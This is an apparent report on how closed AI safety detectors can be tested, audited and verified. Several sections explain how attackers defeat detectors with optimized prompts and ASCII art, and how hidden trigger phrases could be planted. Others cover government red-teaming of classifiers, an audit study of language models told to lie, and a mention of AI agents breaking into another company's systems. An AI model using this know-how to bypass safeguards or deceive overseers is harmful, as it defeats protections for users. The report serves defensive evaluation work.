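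Only a little of the overlap here arises because some categories are hard for every detector. If Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian made unrelated errors within each category, they would share about 7 misses, far fewer than the 47 they do share. Wrong labels may explain more, because when a tester labels a harmless prompt harmful, every detector that correctly lets it through appears to have missed it. Someone should therefore reread the shared misses before the operator blames the detectors.

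### Attackers and hidden triggers

A high score on a fixed set of test items doesn't mean that a detector can withstand someone who keeps trying. If each rewording of a request had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 100 of them would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers do better than random rewording because they learn from each refusal.

Kang and colleagues tested this on five of the stronger detectors. They took harmful items that all five had caught and added text that an automated search had refined using the detectors' responses. In finance, WildGuard caught 77.1% of the ordinary harmful items, and the larger version of Granite Guardian caught 74.3%. After the attack, WildGuard missed 3.6% of the items it had caught before, while Granite Guardian missed 84.2%. An operator who had seen only the ordinary scores would not have known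 about this difference.

Unusual formats can also defeat detectors. Waibl and colleagues tested requests drawn as ASCII art, in which punctuation marks form the shapes of letters. Of 19 detectors, 17 caught less than half of the harmful requests. Lakera Guard flagged 43% of the harmful requests and 44% of the harmless ones, so it did no better than guessing on this format.

Skilled testers can attack the detector for a fixed time and report how many queries or hours each success took. A success shows that an attack is possible. If they find no attack, the time they spent sets a rough minimum on the effort needed, though a more skilled attacker might still succeed.

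A hidden trigger is even harder to find from outside. This is a secret phrase that makes the detector pass any item containing it. The maker or someone who tampered with the training data could have planted it. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities. A test with 3,000 ordinary items would almost certainly not include the right one, so the detector could still score perfectly. Fresh test items don't help much because they are just as unlikely to contain the phrase. The operator can reduce the danger by adding a detector from an unrelated maker, or by having a language model reword each item before the check. Rewording may break up the phrase, but it can also remove the evidence of harm.

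### Keeping the test secret and up to date

A maker who knows the test items can train the detector on them, and its score will then be weak evidence of how it performs on other items. The usual precaution is a secret test set, but if the maker hosts the detector, the tester has to send the maker every item, and the maker can store them all. The set therefore stays secret for only one round of testing. Running a sealed copy on the operator's own machines avoids this, provided the copy can't send data back to the maker.

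Secrecy also makes tests harder for others to check. LatticeFlow AI published the names of its collections of harmless prompts and the random seed it used to select from them, so anyone, including the detectors' makers, can rebuild the same selection. Waibl and colleagues review each request for access to their datasets, but they have published their test software. CeSIA's *BELLS O* documentation shows that this software can call closed services from Lakera, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. A good compromise is to publish the method and the old test items after each round, and write new items for the next.

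The old items can then also help show whether a detector was tuned to them. If it catches 95% of 1,000 published items but only 85% of 1,000 new ones of the same kind and difficulty, the 10-point gap is more than seven times its standard error. Such a gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and the maker has probably tuned the detector to the published set.

Even if a tester has no registered account, the maker could recognise them by a burst of well-known benchmark prompts and give them better or worse answers than customers get. The tester can make this harder by sending new prompts from multiple ordinary customer accounts at unannounced times, mixed with normal traffic.

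Even an honest result goes out of date. Waibl and colleagues compared their results with a run about six months earlier. Lakera Guard's recall on model outputs had risen by 7.8 points, and its false-positive rate on prompts had risen from 16.0% to 20.3%. They think a vendor update is the most likely cause. GPT-5.2, used as a judge, lost 4.3 points of recall on prompts even though they had requested a dated version. A version name fixes the model but not necessarily the software that runs it. Changes in the testers' own methods can also look like changes in a detector. For one open model, a change in how they read its replies accounted for a rise of about 9 points.

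An operator can watch for unannounced changes to a detector by sending it the same set of items every day, called a version fingerprint, and comparing the verdicts with earlier ones. If an update changes 1% of verdicts, the set needs about 300 items to have a 95% chance of showing at least one difference. Borderline items work better because updates are more likely to change their verdicts. If an update changes 10% of the borderline verdicts, 29 borderline items are enough. The operator should first send the set several times on one day, since some detectors vary from run to run without any update. Matching verdicts don't prove that nothing changed, and a maker who recognised the items could keep returning the old verdicts for them.

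### Does the contract allow it?

Software licences have restricted the publication of test results for decades. In the early 1980s, the computer scientist David DeWitt published a comparison in which Oracle's database did badly, and Oracle responded by forbidding customers to publish benchmark results without permission. Lawyers still call such terms "DeWitt clauses".

Waibl et al. and Kang et al. published test results for named closed services, but that doesn't prove that every vendor's terms allow such testing. Terms differ between vendors and change over time. A tester should check for bans on publishing benchmarks and for more general terms that could cover a test. A ban on bypassing safety measures could apply to an attack on the detector, and a ban on reverse engineering could apply to a large set of borderline queries. A rule against harmful content could let the vendor close an account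 just for sending the test items.

An operator can best settle the terms of testing before it signs a contract with the detector's maker. The contract should allow the operator, and an auditor it chooses, to test the detector with harmful items through ordinary accounts and to publish the error rates. It should not require notice before each test, because a maker who knows the date can prepare. The maker can reasonably ask for time to repair the detector before anyone publishes the items that got through, but it has a much weaker reason to withhold the error rates.

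## What do auditors gain by seeing the design in confidence?

Outside tests are unlikely to find a hidden trigger, and their results are misleading if the maker recognises the tester and uses a better detector than customers get. An auditor who can inspect the training data, the weights and the software that serves customers has a better chance of catching either problem. The maker can allow this without publishing the design by showing it to a few auditors who sign a confidentiality agreement and publish only their conclusion.

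Companies already share secrets in confidence with financial auditors, possible buyers and product-testing laboratories, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for private audits of the leading AI companies. Two older certification schemes for security products set out in detail who sees what.

### Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. An evaluation goes roughly as follows.

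1. The maker writes a security target. This document defines which parts of the product the evaluation covers, which threats they should resist, what conditions the maker assumes and which security functions it claims.
2. The maker pays a laboratory licensed under a national scheme and gives it design evidence in confidence. At the fourth of seven levels and above, this includes source code or circuit designs.
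3. The laboratory compares the evidence with the claims, repeats some of the maker's tests, adds its own and tries to break the product.
4. The laboratory sends a detailed technical report to a government certification body, such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. The public doesn't see this report.
5. The certification body reviews the work and publishes a certificate, a shorter certification report and the security target. The maker may first remove proprietary details from the target.

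The seven levels describe how deeply the laboratory examined the product. A higher level doesn't mean that the product resists more kinds of attack, because the attacks it must resist are set out in the security target. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in 2002, but the requirements it met were written for systems whose users are not hostile and that need protection only against casual or accidental break-ins. A buyer who knew only the level could easily have expected more. The maker of a detector could likewise get a high level while claiming only to catch undisguised threats written in plain English.

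Common Criteria also gives a secret design some credit, which Kerckhoffs would not have done. To rate an attack, the laboratory adds up points for the time, skill, equipment, access and inside knowledge it requires. In version 3.1 of the method, an attack that takes an expert up to a week with ordinary equipment and public information scores 7 points, in the lowest band. If the attack also requires the maker's most closely guarded design information, it scores 18, two bands higher. The extra points are justified only while that information stays secret, so from level 3 the laboratory also checks how the maker protects its design files.

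### FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 is a narrower US government standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and holds keys. Federal agencies that encrypt sensitive data must use validated modules, so makers have a strong reason to get theirs validated.

An accredited laboratory receives the module with its design documents and source code, runs prescribed tests and writes a report. Staff of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security review the report and, if it satisfies them, list the module on a public website. The maker must also publish a security policy that explains what the module does, who may use which functions and how to run it in its approved mode. The policy leaves out the source code and the detailed design.

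| | Common Criteria | FIPS 140-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Certificate, certification report, security target | Certificate, security policy |
| Confidential | Design evidence, the laboratory's technical report | Design documents, source code, the laboratory's test report |
| What a reader learns | The version, the claims and threats covered, the depth of the examination | The version, the security level, the approved algorithms, the platforms used in testing |
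| What a reader doesn't learn | Whether threats outside the security target would succeed | Whether the product around the module uses it safely |

Neither certificate gives a probability that the product will fail, and a confidential review can miss a serious flaw. In 2017, researchers led by a team at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic announced that many chips from the German maker Infineon generated weak RSA keys, which let an attacker work out the private key from the public one. The faulty software dated from 2012 or earlier, and products containing it had passed both Common Criteria and FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the American standard. The researchers found the flaw without access to Infineon's secret method, by noticing a pattern in the keys it produced.

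Detectors would be harder to certify than cryptographic modules. The encryption standard defines the correct output for a given key and message, so a laboratory can compare the module's output with known answers. Nobody has a list of correct verdicts for all borderline messages, so a laboratory would have to measure a detector's error rates as well as read its design.

### How much does inside access add?

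The value of inside access depends on what the auditor wants to find out. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured it for three kinds of audit. In each, they used a small neural network as the auditor and varied its size, its number of queries and its access to the audited model. At the lowest level of access, the auditor received only the model's answer. The next level added the raw scores behind the answer, and further levels added hidden layers (the model's intermediate calculations), starting with the layer closest to the answer.

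| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor wants to know | How much the average prediction differs between two groups | Whether the reported answer belongs to this input or to another one | Whether the model lied |
| Audited models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each classifier | Between 100 and 3,000 for each language model |
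| What helped most | More queries, larger auditor network | More access | The hidden layer closest to the answer |

For all but the smaller auditor networks, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error in the estimated fairness gap by 0.04 to 0.10. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's answers, so the auditor can estimate it from the answers alone.

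Goyal and colleagues scored the other two audits by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the auditor rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. For example, if two manipulated answers get suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest ones get 0.6 and 0.2, the manipulated answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect auditor gets 1.

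To imitate a dishonest developer, the researchers replaced the classifier's answer to one input with its answer to a similar input that it classified the other way with about the same confidence. An auditor who saw only the verdict did no better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.50), regardless of the number of queries or the size of its network, because a bare "yes" looks the same whichever input it belongs to. On average, seeing the raw score as well raised the AUROC by 0.08, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the first layer by 0.05, bringing it to roughly 0.69. Queries beyond about 100 per model helped little.

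**Lies.** The language models had either answered true-or-false questions honestly or followed an instruction to deceive. The auditor reached an average AUROC of 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, slightly less than the 0.92 it reached with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, it reached 0.98. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, though the Mistral model, one of four, was an exception.

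The auditor did much worse on kinds of lie it hadn't trained on, such as a model falsely denying that it knows something. With full access and the most data, its average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for two of the models it did no better than guessing on one kind of lie. Extra transcripts often made these results slightly worse, perhaps because the auditor's network learned details specific to the lies in its training data.

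### Which of these results apply to guardrails?

None of the audited systems was a guardrail, and the small classifiers took only five numbers as input. The fairness result probably applies best to guardrails, because recall and false-positive rate, like the fairness measure, are averages of a model's answers. An auditor measuring them should therefore gain more from extra labelled items than from the weights.

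The manipulation result matches the worry that a maker will answer the auditor's queries from a different detector. Verdicts alone won't reveal this if each one is plausible. But the simulated auditor had first trained on about 1,050 classifiers for which the researchers knew every manipulation, and no real auditor has that many. An auditor could more easily compare the verdicts with those from an ordinary customer's account, or use confidential access to check which program handles customers' requests.

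The lie results suggest that a maker may not have to show everything, since one hidden layer gave most of the benefit. They also suggest that a tool an auditor builds to find one kind of flaw may be unreliable for finding another.

The most relevant evidence on hidden triggers is an earlier exercise, cited by Goyal and colleagues, in which researchers trained a language model to have a hidden objective and challenged teams to find it. A team with the weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only send queries failed. With so few teams, the result is inconclusive, because one team may have been more skilled. Still, the training data is an obvious place to look for a planted phrase that no list of test prompts would contain.

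### Government testers at OpenAI and Anthropic

The clearest cases of confidential access to working detectors involve two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. Both tested safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) list what the companies shared. The OpenAI column covers the UK institute's work on biological misuse.

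| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased safeguards | Prototypes | Prototypes, including early Constitutional Classifiers |
| Models with safeguards removed | Yes | Yes, along with partly and fully protected ones |
| Policy | Internal guidance on biological misuse | Detailed rules, including specific prohibited requests |
| Inside the detector | The written reasoning of its monitoring models | Classifier scores and details of the architecture |
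| Other help | Account bans and some safeguards switched off | A list of known vulnerabilities |

The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave the institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reported that the companies also shared training data, but neither company mentions this in its post. The companies also don't say in these posts that the testers received a detector's weights.

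The British institute began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the release of GPT-5 that August. The teams met about once a week. Testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers tried again. OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. It retrained parts of its classifiers and changed how it enforced its policy. It also corrected product settings that had let harmful material pass without triggering moderation, a problem that an audit of the classifier alone would have missed.

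The government testers found several weaknesses in Anthropic's classifiers. One led the company to restructure its safeguards, because a fix for that one attack would not have stopped related ones. CAISI also found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

Inside access helped these testers work faster. Anthropic says that details of the architecture let them target promising areas instead of searching blindly, and that live scores helped them refine their attacks. But neither company compared them with an equally skilled team without this access, so nobody knows how many of the flaws outsiders would have found.

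An attack found this way may also be much harder for a real attacker to develop. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers and acknowledges that some of the failures would be much harder to find without their access. According to OpenAI, the British institute judged by the end of the testing that finding one attack that worked across harmful requests took sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. An ordinary account would probably have been banned before the attack was ready. An operator therefore needs to test with inside help to find flaws, and under normal conditions to estimate how much effort an attack takes.

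The public learned much less than the testers. The companies described the types of flaw and how they fixed them, but didn't give recall or false-positive rates from before and after the fixes. The institute's statement is a few paragraphs long and refers readers to the companies' posts for details, as does a statement from NIST. Most of what the public knows about these tests therefore comes from the companies that were tested.

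### A nuclear classifier with secrets on both sides

In the government tests, the company held most of the secrets, but both sides had secrets to protect when Anthropic built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. Its partner was the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The NNSA couldn't disclose classified knowledge of what makes a question dangerous, and Anthropic couldn't hand over its users' conversations.

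According to Anthropic, NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of warning signs that distinguish weapons development from nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote it at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it, and Anthropic turned it into a classifier.

To test the classifier, Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless. It ran the classifier on them and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the intended labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process. Neither side had to show the other its most sensitive material.

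The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of all its labels were correct. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful, so a test of 300 prompts, for example, would include about 80 harmless ones. Zero false alarms in 80 independent prompts would still be consistent with a false-positive rate of up to about 3.6%, at 95% confidence. Prompts generated from the same examples are probably not independent, which would make the uncertainty larger.

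The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of Claude's real traffic. During a period of news about the Middle East, it flagged conversations that only discussed current events. A later step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's testers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic says the classifier worked well on real traffic but gives no error rates for it.

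This method could work for other closed detectors whose operators have confidential data. For example, a hospital could describe the kinds of messages it receives and have someone write artificial ones, so the maker never sees a patient's words. The method's weakness is that the maker ran the test. The NNSA could confirm that the reported scores matched the labels, but that alone wouldn't show that the scores came from the version later used on customers.

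### Standards for evidence and access

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, recommends that AI developers follow a general five-step procedure for such evaluations.

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they should stop and what the developer assumes.
2. List the safeguards, including those that keep attackers off the system and those that keep protection up to date.
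3. Gather evidence that they work, for example from attacks by skilled testers and from fixed test sets, and have third parties produce or assess some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new attacks can make old evidence worthless.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why.

The institute accepts that some details are commercially sensitive and that not everyone involved needs all of them. It wants third parties to review the final justification and suggests that developers publish a version with sensitive parts removed. For a closed detector, the developer could publish the claim "this detector should stop novices from getting help with biological weapons" with a summary of the evidence, and show the auditor what the detector is known to miss.

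Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much a reader should trust the result, which the procedure alone doesn't show. At level 1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, they see more non-public material, rely less on the company's claims and examine its practices as a whole. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues regard level 1 as the best of current practice, want the most advanced companies to reach level 2 soon, and say that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

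These levels grade the audit, as the Common Criteria levels do. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change. This suits detectors, because the maker of a hosted detector can replace it overnight.

Confidential access can lead to leaks. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the complete model soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) cite this case in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They work with the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, and drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the project, which covers private but not government evaluators of AI models.

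Their report uses three levels of access. For a detector, AL1 would mean verdicts and basic documentation, AL2 would add scores and more detail about training and safeguards, and AL3 would include the weights and training data. The report also rates the risks of each type of access. It rates reading a model's internals as high risk for theft and accidental exposure, and sending queries as high risk for helping someone bypass the safeguards. Access to evaluation results, which would include the list of known misses, is also rated high risk for accidental exposure. The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative.

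To reduce these risks, they recommend that auditors get only the access their task needs, through accounts that expire automatically. Auditors would examine weights in a closed environment that blocks copying, and the developer would log their sessions. Contracts would require auditors to destroy the data afterwards and forbid them from collecting the model's answers to train an imitation. These controls are sensible, but an auditor who has destroyed all the evidence can't defend a finding that is disputed a year later, so the contract should also specify who keeps a sealed copy.

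Hurel and colleagues ask the industry to agree on common names for levels of access, common rules for granting and ending access, and a way to share lessons from security incidents. No international standard for such access existed when they wrote.

### Can a maker get a guardrail certified?

No public scheme appears to certify guardrail products for how well they detect harm, and the nearest equivalents assess organisations. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tell auditors to check that a model provider filters harmful inputs and outputs, has testers attack its controls regularly, measures how well the controls work and acts on the findings. A provider could meet these requirements with a mediocre detector, because the guidelines for these controls set no minimum recall or maximum false-positive rate.

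A scheme may still emerge. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped to found and the Linux Foundation hosts. Appia plans to turn international standards into practical specifications for assessing AI. In principle, a maker could also write its own security target and submit a detector for Common Criteria evaluation. The certificate would be much more useful to an operator if it also gave the detector's error rates on fresh test items, the hours skilled attackers spent trying to defeat it, and an expiry date tied to its version.

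### Who pays, who redacts and who checks?

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to avoid upsetting the company that pays. Common Criteria and FIPS 140-3 have the same problem because the maker pays the laboratory, so a government body reviews the laboratory's work before issuing a certificate. Brundage and colleagues want something similar for AI, a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also recommend that auditors disclose financial ties, work on standard terms and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Several of these researchers work for organisations that audit AI companies and would gain from demand for audits, but the safeguards would also restrict those organisations.

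When tests are publicly funded, as the British institute's are, the company pays no fee. It still has influence, because it could decline the next voluntary test if it disliked the results.

A company that can remove confidential details from a report may also be able to remove embarrassing ones. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, although both had publicly endorsed editorial independence the month before. One contract that Reuters saw barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

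Anthropic replied that evaluators it has already worked with control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it doesn't seek approval over whole reports, but it removes confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. That disclosure helps, but readers still can't tell whether a missing passage contained a trade secret or a bad result.

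The Financial Express opinion article *Question mark over AI giants' audits* suggests a better arrangement, in which an independent reviewer with security expertise decides which dangerous details to withhold. The public report would still contain the auditor's conclusion, the reasons for each redaction and any serious disagreement. For a detector, the maker and auditor could go further and agree before the audit that the maker can't redact error rates. Error rates reveal little about the design, so the maker would have trouble calling them a trade secret.

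A company can also limit what auditors see. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers then investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues note that the inquiry was limited to seven questions agreed in advance and that the researchers couldn't query the main model involved.

OpenAI has since named four outside assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises their terms. One assessor, Apollo Research, will work inside OpenAI for four months, but OpenAI may withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons and will choose which staff the assessors can interview. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

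The companies reply that wider access brings wider risks. According to Reuters' sources, they fear that embedded evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. Hurel and colleagues also advise evaluators to request only what they need. A narrow scope is easier to accept for one detector than for a whole AI company, because less material is relevant. An auditor looking for a planted trigger needs the training data, the weights and the record of changes, but not the maker's business plans. Still, the auditor has to be free to follow an unexpected finding, and the audit report should list every access request the maker refused.

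Readers have to take a confidential audit on trust because they can't inspect the evidence, and sometimes they can't read the rules either. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported that the Trump administration had decided not to publish its framework for voluntary government reviews of AI models. With Common Criteria, anyone can at least read the standard and the security target to see what the laboratory was supposed to check.

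An audit report can also include claims that outsiders can test. If it gives a detector's exact version, recall and false-positive rate, a customer can run new items of the same kind through the detector and see whether the results are similar. The Infineon case shows that outsiders sometimes catch what a confidential review missed. But these tests can't confirm that the auditor saw the same detector that customers use, or that the training data contained no planted trigger, so the customer has to take the auditor's word for both.

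## Can cryptography or secure hardware prove claims about a hidden detector?

A customer who relies on a confidential audit has to trust that the maker still runs the detector the auditor saw. Secure hardware and cryptography can instead let the customer's own software check this for each verdict. They help much less with a planted trigger, and they can't improve a weak detector.

Suppose a guardrail allows the email with the price list, and the maker sends a proof along with the verdict. The proof could support any of three claims, which are easy to confuse:

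- **Execution:** this detector ran on this email and returned "allow".
- **Identity:** this is the detector that the auditor tested.
- **Quality:** this detector catches most harmful emails and flags few harmless ones.

A maker can prove that a detector ran even if nobody has ever tested that detector. The maker can also pass an audit with one detector and serve customers with a cheaper one, so a good audit report doesn't show that customers are getting the detector that was audited. Claims about a detector's quality depend on test data, and cryptography can at most show that the maker calculated a test result correctly.

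### How an enclave proves that a guardrail ran

A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated area of a computer whose contents the machine's owner can't read or secretly alter. Phones use enclaves to check fingerprints and protect cryptographic keys, and cloud companies rent them out as "confidential computing". An enclave can also produce an attestation, a hardware-signed statement identifying the program that ran inside the enclave.

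Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used attestation for agents that strangers can talk to. Someone who chats with a bot on Telegram can't tell whether its developer really runs the guardrail it advertises, and the developer doesn't want to publish the bot's instructions. Their system proves that the guardrail ran while the instructions stay private:

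1. The developer puts a public guardrail and its settings into a wrapper program, whose code is also public. Everything that enters or leaves the agent, including tool calls, goes through the wrapper.
2. The enclave loads the wrapper, and the hardware computes a hash of it, called the measurement.
3. The developer loads the private agent into the wrapper. The hardware has already taken the measurement, so the measurement contains nothing about the agent.
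4. A user sends a message *x*. The wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and obtains the response *r*.
5. The wrapper computes Hash(*x*, *r*) and requests an attestation. The hardware signs a document that contains the measurement and this hash, using a key that the cloud provider or chip maker vouches for.
6. The user checks the signature, computes the measurement of the public wrapper and compares it with the one in the document. The user then does the same with the hash of the message and response.

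If everything matches, the response came from the wrapper containing the advertised guardrail. The check takes about 5 milliseconds and needs no connection to the developer.

Jin and colleagues tested their own system by changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100 and the response in another 100. The check detected the change every time. They did not attack the enclave itself in any of these trials.

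The enclave made the agent slower. The table gives average times from two tests, one with a content filter and one with a tool that looks up factual claims on the web.

| Step | In the enclave | Without it | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter (Llama Guard 3) | 0.55 s | 0.42 s | 30% |
| Agent's response in that test | 2.83 s | 2.05 s | 38% |
| Fact check (Loki) | 20.4 s | 16.0 s | 28% |
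| Agent's response in that test | 2.41 s | 1.93 s | 25% |

Producing the attestation took another tenth of a second. The machine with the enclave cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the $0.0104 for a small ordinary one, mainly because the enclave has to hold a complete copy of the software in memory. The difference is small in absolute terms, about $140 a month instead of $8, and it would be smaller for an operator who already rents a large machine.

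Llama Guard 3, the guardrail in the first test, caught only 54% of the unsafe items, and only 59% of its flags were correct. Users could therefore receive a harmful response with a valid proof. A dishonest developer can also keep adjusting an agent's bad advice until it passes a public guardrail. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising a proof of execution as a proof of safety.

The measurement also left out the model's weights. It covered only the wrapper's code, which called Llama Guard through an outside web service, so users still had to trust that service to run the right model. An enclave that extends to a graphics processor can hold the model too. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a test environment for regulators built this way, with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100. The signed evidence includes a hash of the model's weights, and several regulators can check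 the same evidence without seeing the weights. The paper reports that attestation added less than 1% to the running time.

### Turning the scheme around for a secret detector

Proof-of-Guardrail has a public guardrail and a private agent, whereas the maker of a closed detector wants to keep the guardrail itself private. This breaks the last step of the procedure, because users can't compute the expected measurement of a program they have never seen. An auditor can supply it instead:

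1. The maker gives the auditor the complete detector in confidence, including its weights, its threshold and the program that runs them.
2. The auditor tests the detector and computes a fingerprint of the whole package, which is again a hash.
3. The auditor signs and publishes a short certificate with the fingerprint, the recall, the false-positive rate and an expiry date.
4. The maker runs the same package in an enclave. Each verdict comes with an attestation that contains the fingerprint and a hash of the item, the verdict and a single-use number chosen by the operator.
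5. The operator's software checks the signatures of the hardware and the auditor, compares the fingerprints and recomputes the hash.

If the maker raises the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9, the fingerprint changes, and the operator's software detects this at the next call. A daily set of test items might miss the change.

The attestation has to cover the detector's weights. In Jin and colleagues' design, the private part enters the enclave after the measurement, so the attestation doesn't cover it. A maker who loaded a detector's weights the same way could replace them without changing the measurement. To make a replacement detectable, the measured program can hash the weights as it loads them and include the hash in every attestation.

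In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues proposed a similar idea called attestable audits. According to Jin and colleagues, it ensures that the model a user communicates with has provably passed a security audit. Jin and colleagues consider their own system more flexible because a developer can adopt an already tested guardrail without repeating a full audit, but this works only if the guardrail is public. The maker of a closed detector needs a new certificate for every update, so one that retrains its detector weekly to keep up with new attacks would need an auditor who can test and sign every week.

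Even with a valid certificate and attestation, the operator has to trust several parties and components:

- **The chip maker and cloud provider.** Anyone who stole their signing keys could forge attestations. Jin and colleagues trust Amazon both to measure the code correctly and to protect the keys.
- **Whoever can touch the machine.** Duddu and colleagues exclude attacks that need physical access.
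- **The program in the enclave.** If a flaw lets someone run commands inside it, they can bypass the detector while the measurement stays the same. Jin and colleagues suggest loading only text instructions, and no executable code, after the measurement.
- **Every outside service the program calls.**
- **The auditor,** who must have tested the detector competently and reported the results honestly.

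A user of the operator's product must also trust the operator. The attestation shows that the detector returned "block", but the operator could ignore the verdict or send the detector a different message. The wrapper in Proof-of-Guardrail avoids both problems by running the agent and enforcing the verdict inside the same enclave.

Enclaves also make it safer for the maker to give the operator a sealed copy of the detector, because an enclave decrypts the weights only in protected memory. The program inside can count queries and stop at a limit, so the operator can't test the detector endlessly in private. But the operator then has physical access to the machine, so the maker bears the risk of a physical attack, which Duddu and colleagues leave out.

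### Commitments

Cryptography can provide similar guarantees without relying on a chip maker. The basic tool is a commitment, a published value that fixes a secret file without revealing it. The maker takes the detector's files *W*, picks a random number *ρ* and publishes

*c* = Commit(*W*; *ρ*)

In a simple version, *c* is the hash of *W* and the random number together. A commitment has to be hiding, which means that *c* reveals nothing about *W*, and binding, which means that the maker can't later find a different file that fits the same *c*. The random number matters most for small secrets. Without it, someone who suspected that a short rule list contained a particular pattern could hash likely versions of the list and look for a match.

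A commitment takes very little time to make and can already settle some disputes. If a user claims that the maker secretly loosened the detector after an audit, the maker can show *W* and *ρ* to a court's expert, who recomputes *c*. But the commitment doesn't prove that the committed file produced any live verdict. The maker could commit to an excellent detector and use a different one to answer customers.

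### Proving a verdict without showing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof can make this connection by showing that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. For a detector, the statement would be: "The maker knows weights *W* and a number *ρ* that fit the commitment *c*, and the detector with these weights gives verdict *y* on item *x*." The operator sees *c*, *x*, *y* and the proof, but not *W* or *ρ*. If an auditor has signed *c*, the proof shows both that the detector was run correctly and that it is the one whose commitment the auditor signed.

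Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, distinguish such proofs of inference from proofs of testing and proofs of training. A proof of testing shows that a model achieved a reported score on a given test set. A proof of training shows that the weights came from a declared training procedure and a committed dataset.

All of these take a lot of computation because the maker has to express the calculation as a long list of simple arithmetic steps and prove that each one is correct. One pass through GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, takes more than 100 million multiplications. Exponentials and some other functions don't reduce to additions and multiplications, so many systems replace them with tables of precomputed values. The proof then covers a slightly rounded version of the model. The maker has to run the same rounded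 version for customers, or a borderline item could get a verdict that the maker can't prove.

Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, tries to speed this up by proving each layer of the model separately, so that many machines can work in parallel. Commitments link each layer's output to the next layer's input, so the maker can't swap in different numbers between layers. The table compares this system with three earlier ones. Wang took the figures for ZKML and zkGPT from their developers' reports. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) gives the figure for zkLLM.

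| System | Model | Time for one proof | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | GPT-2 | 67 minutes | 7.8 KB |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 22 seconds | 101 KB |
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes | About 200 KB |
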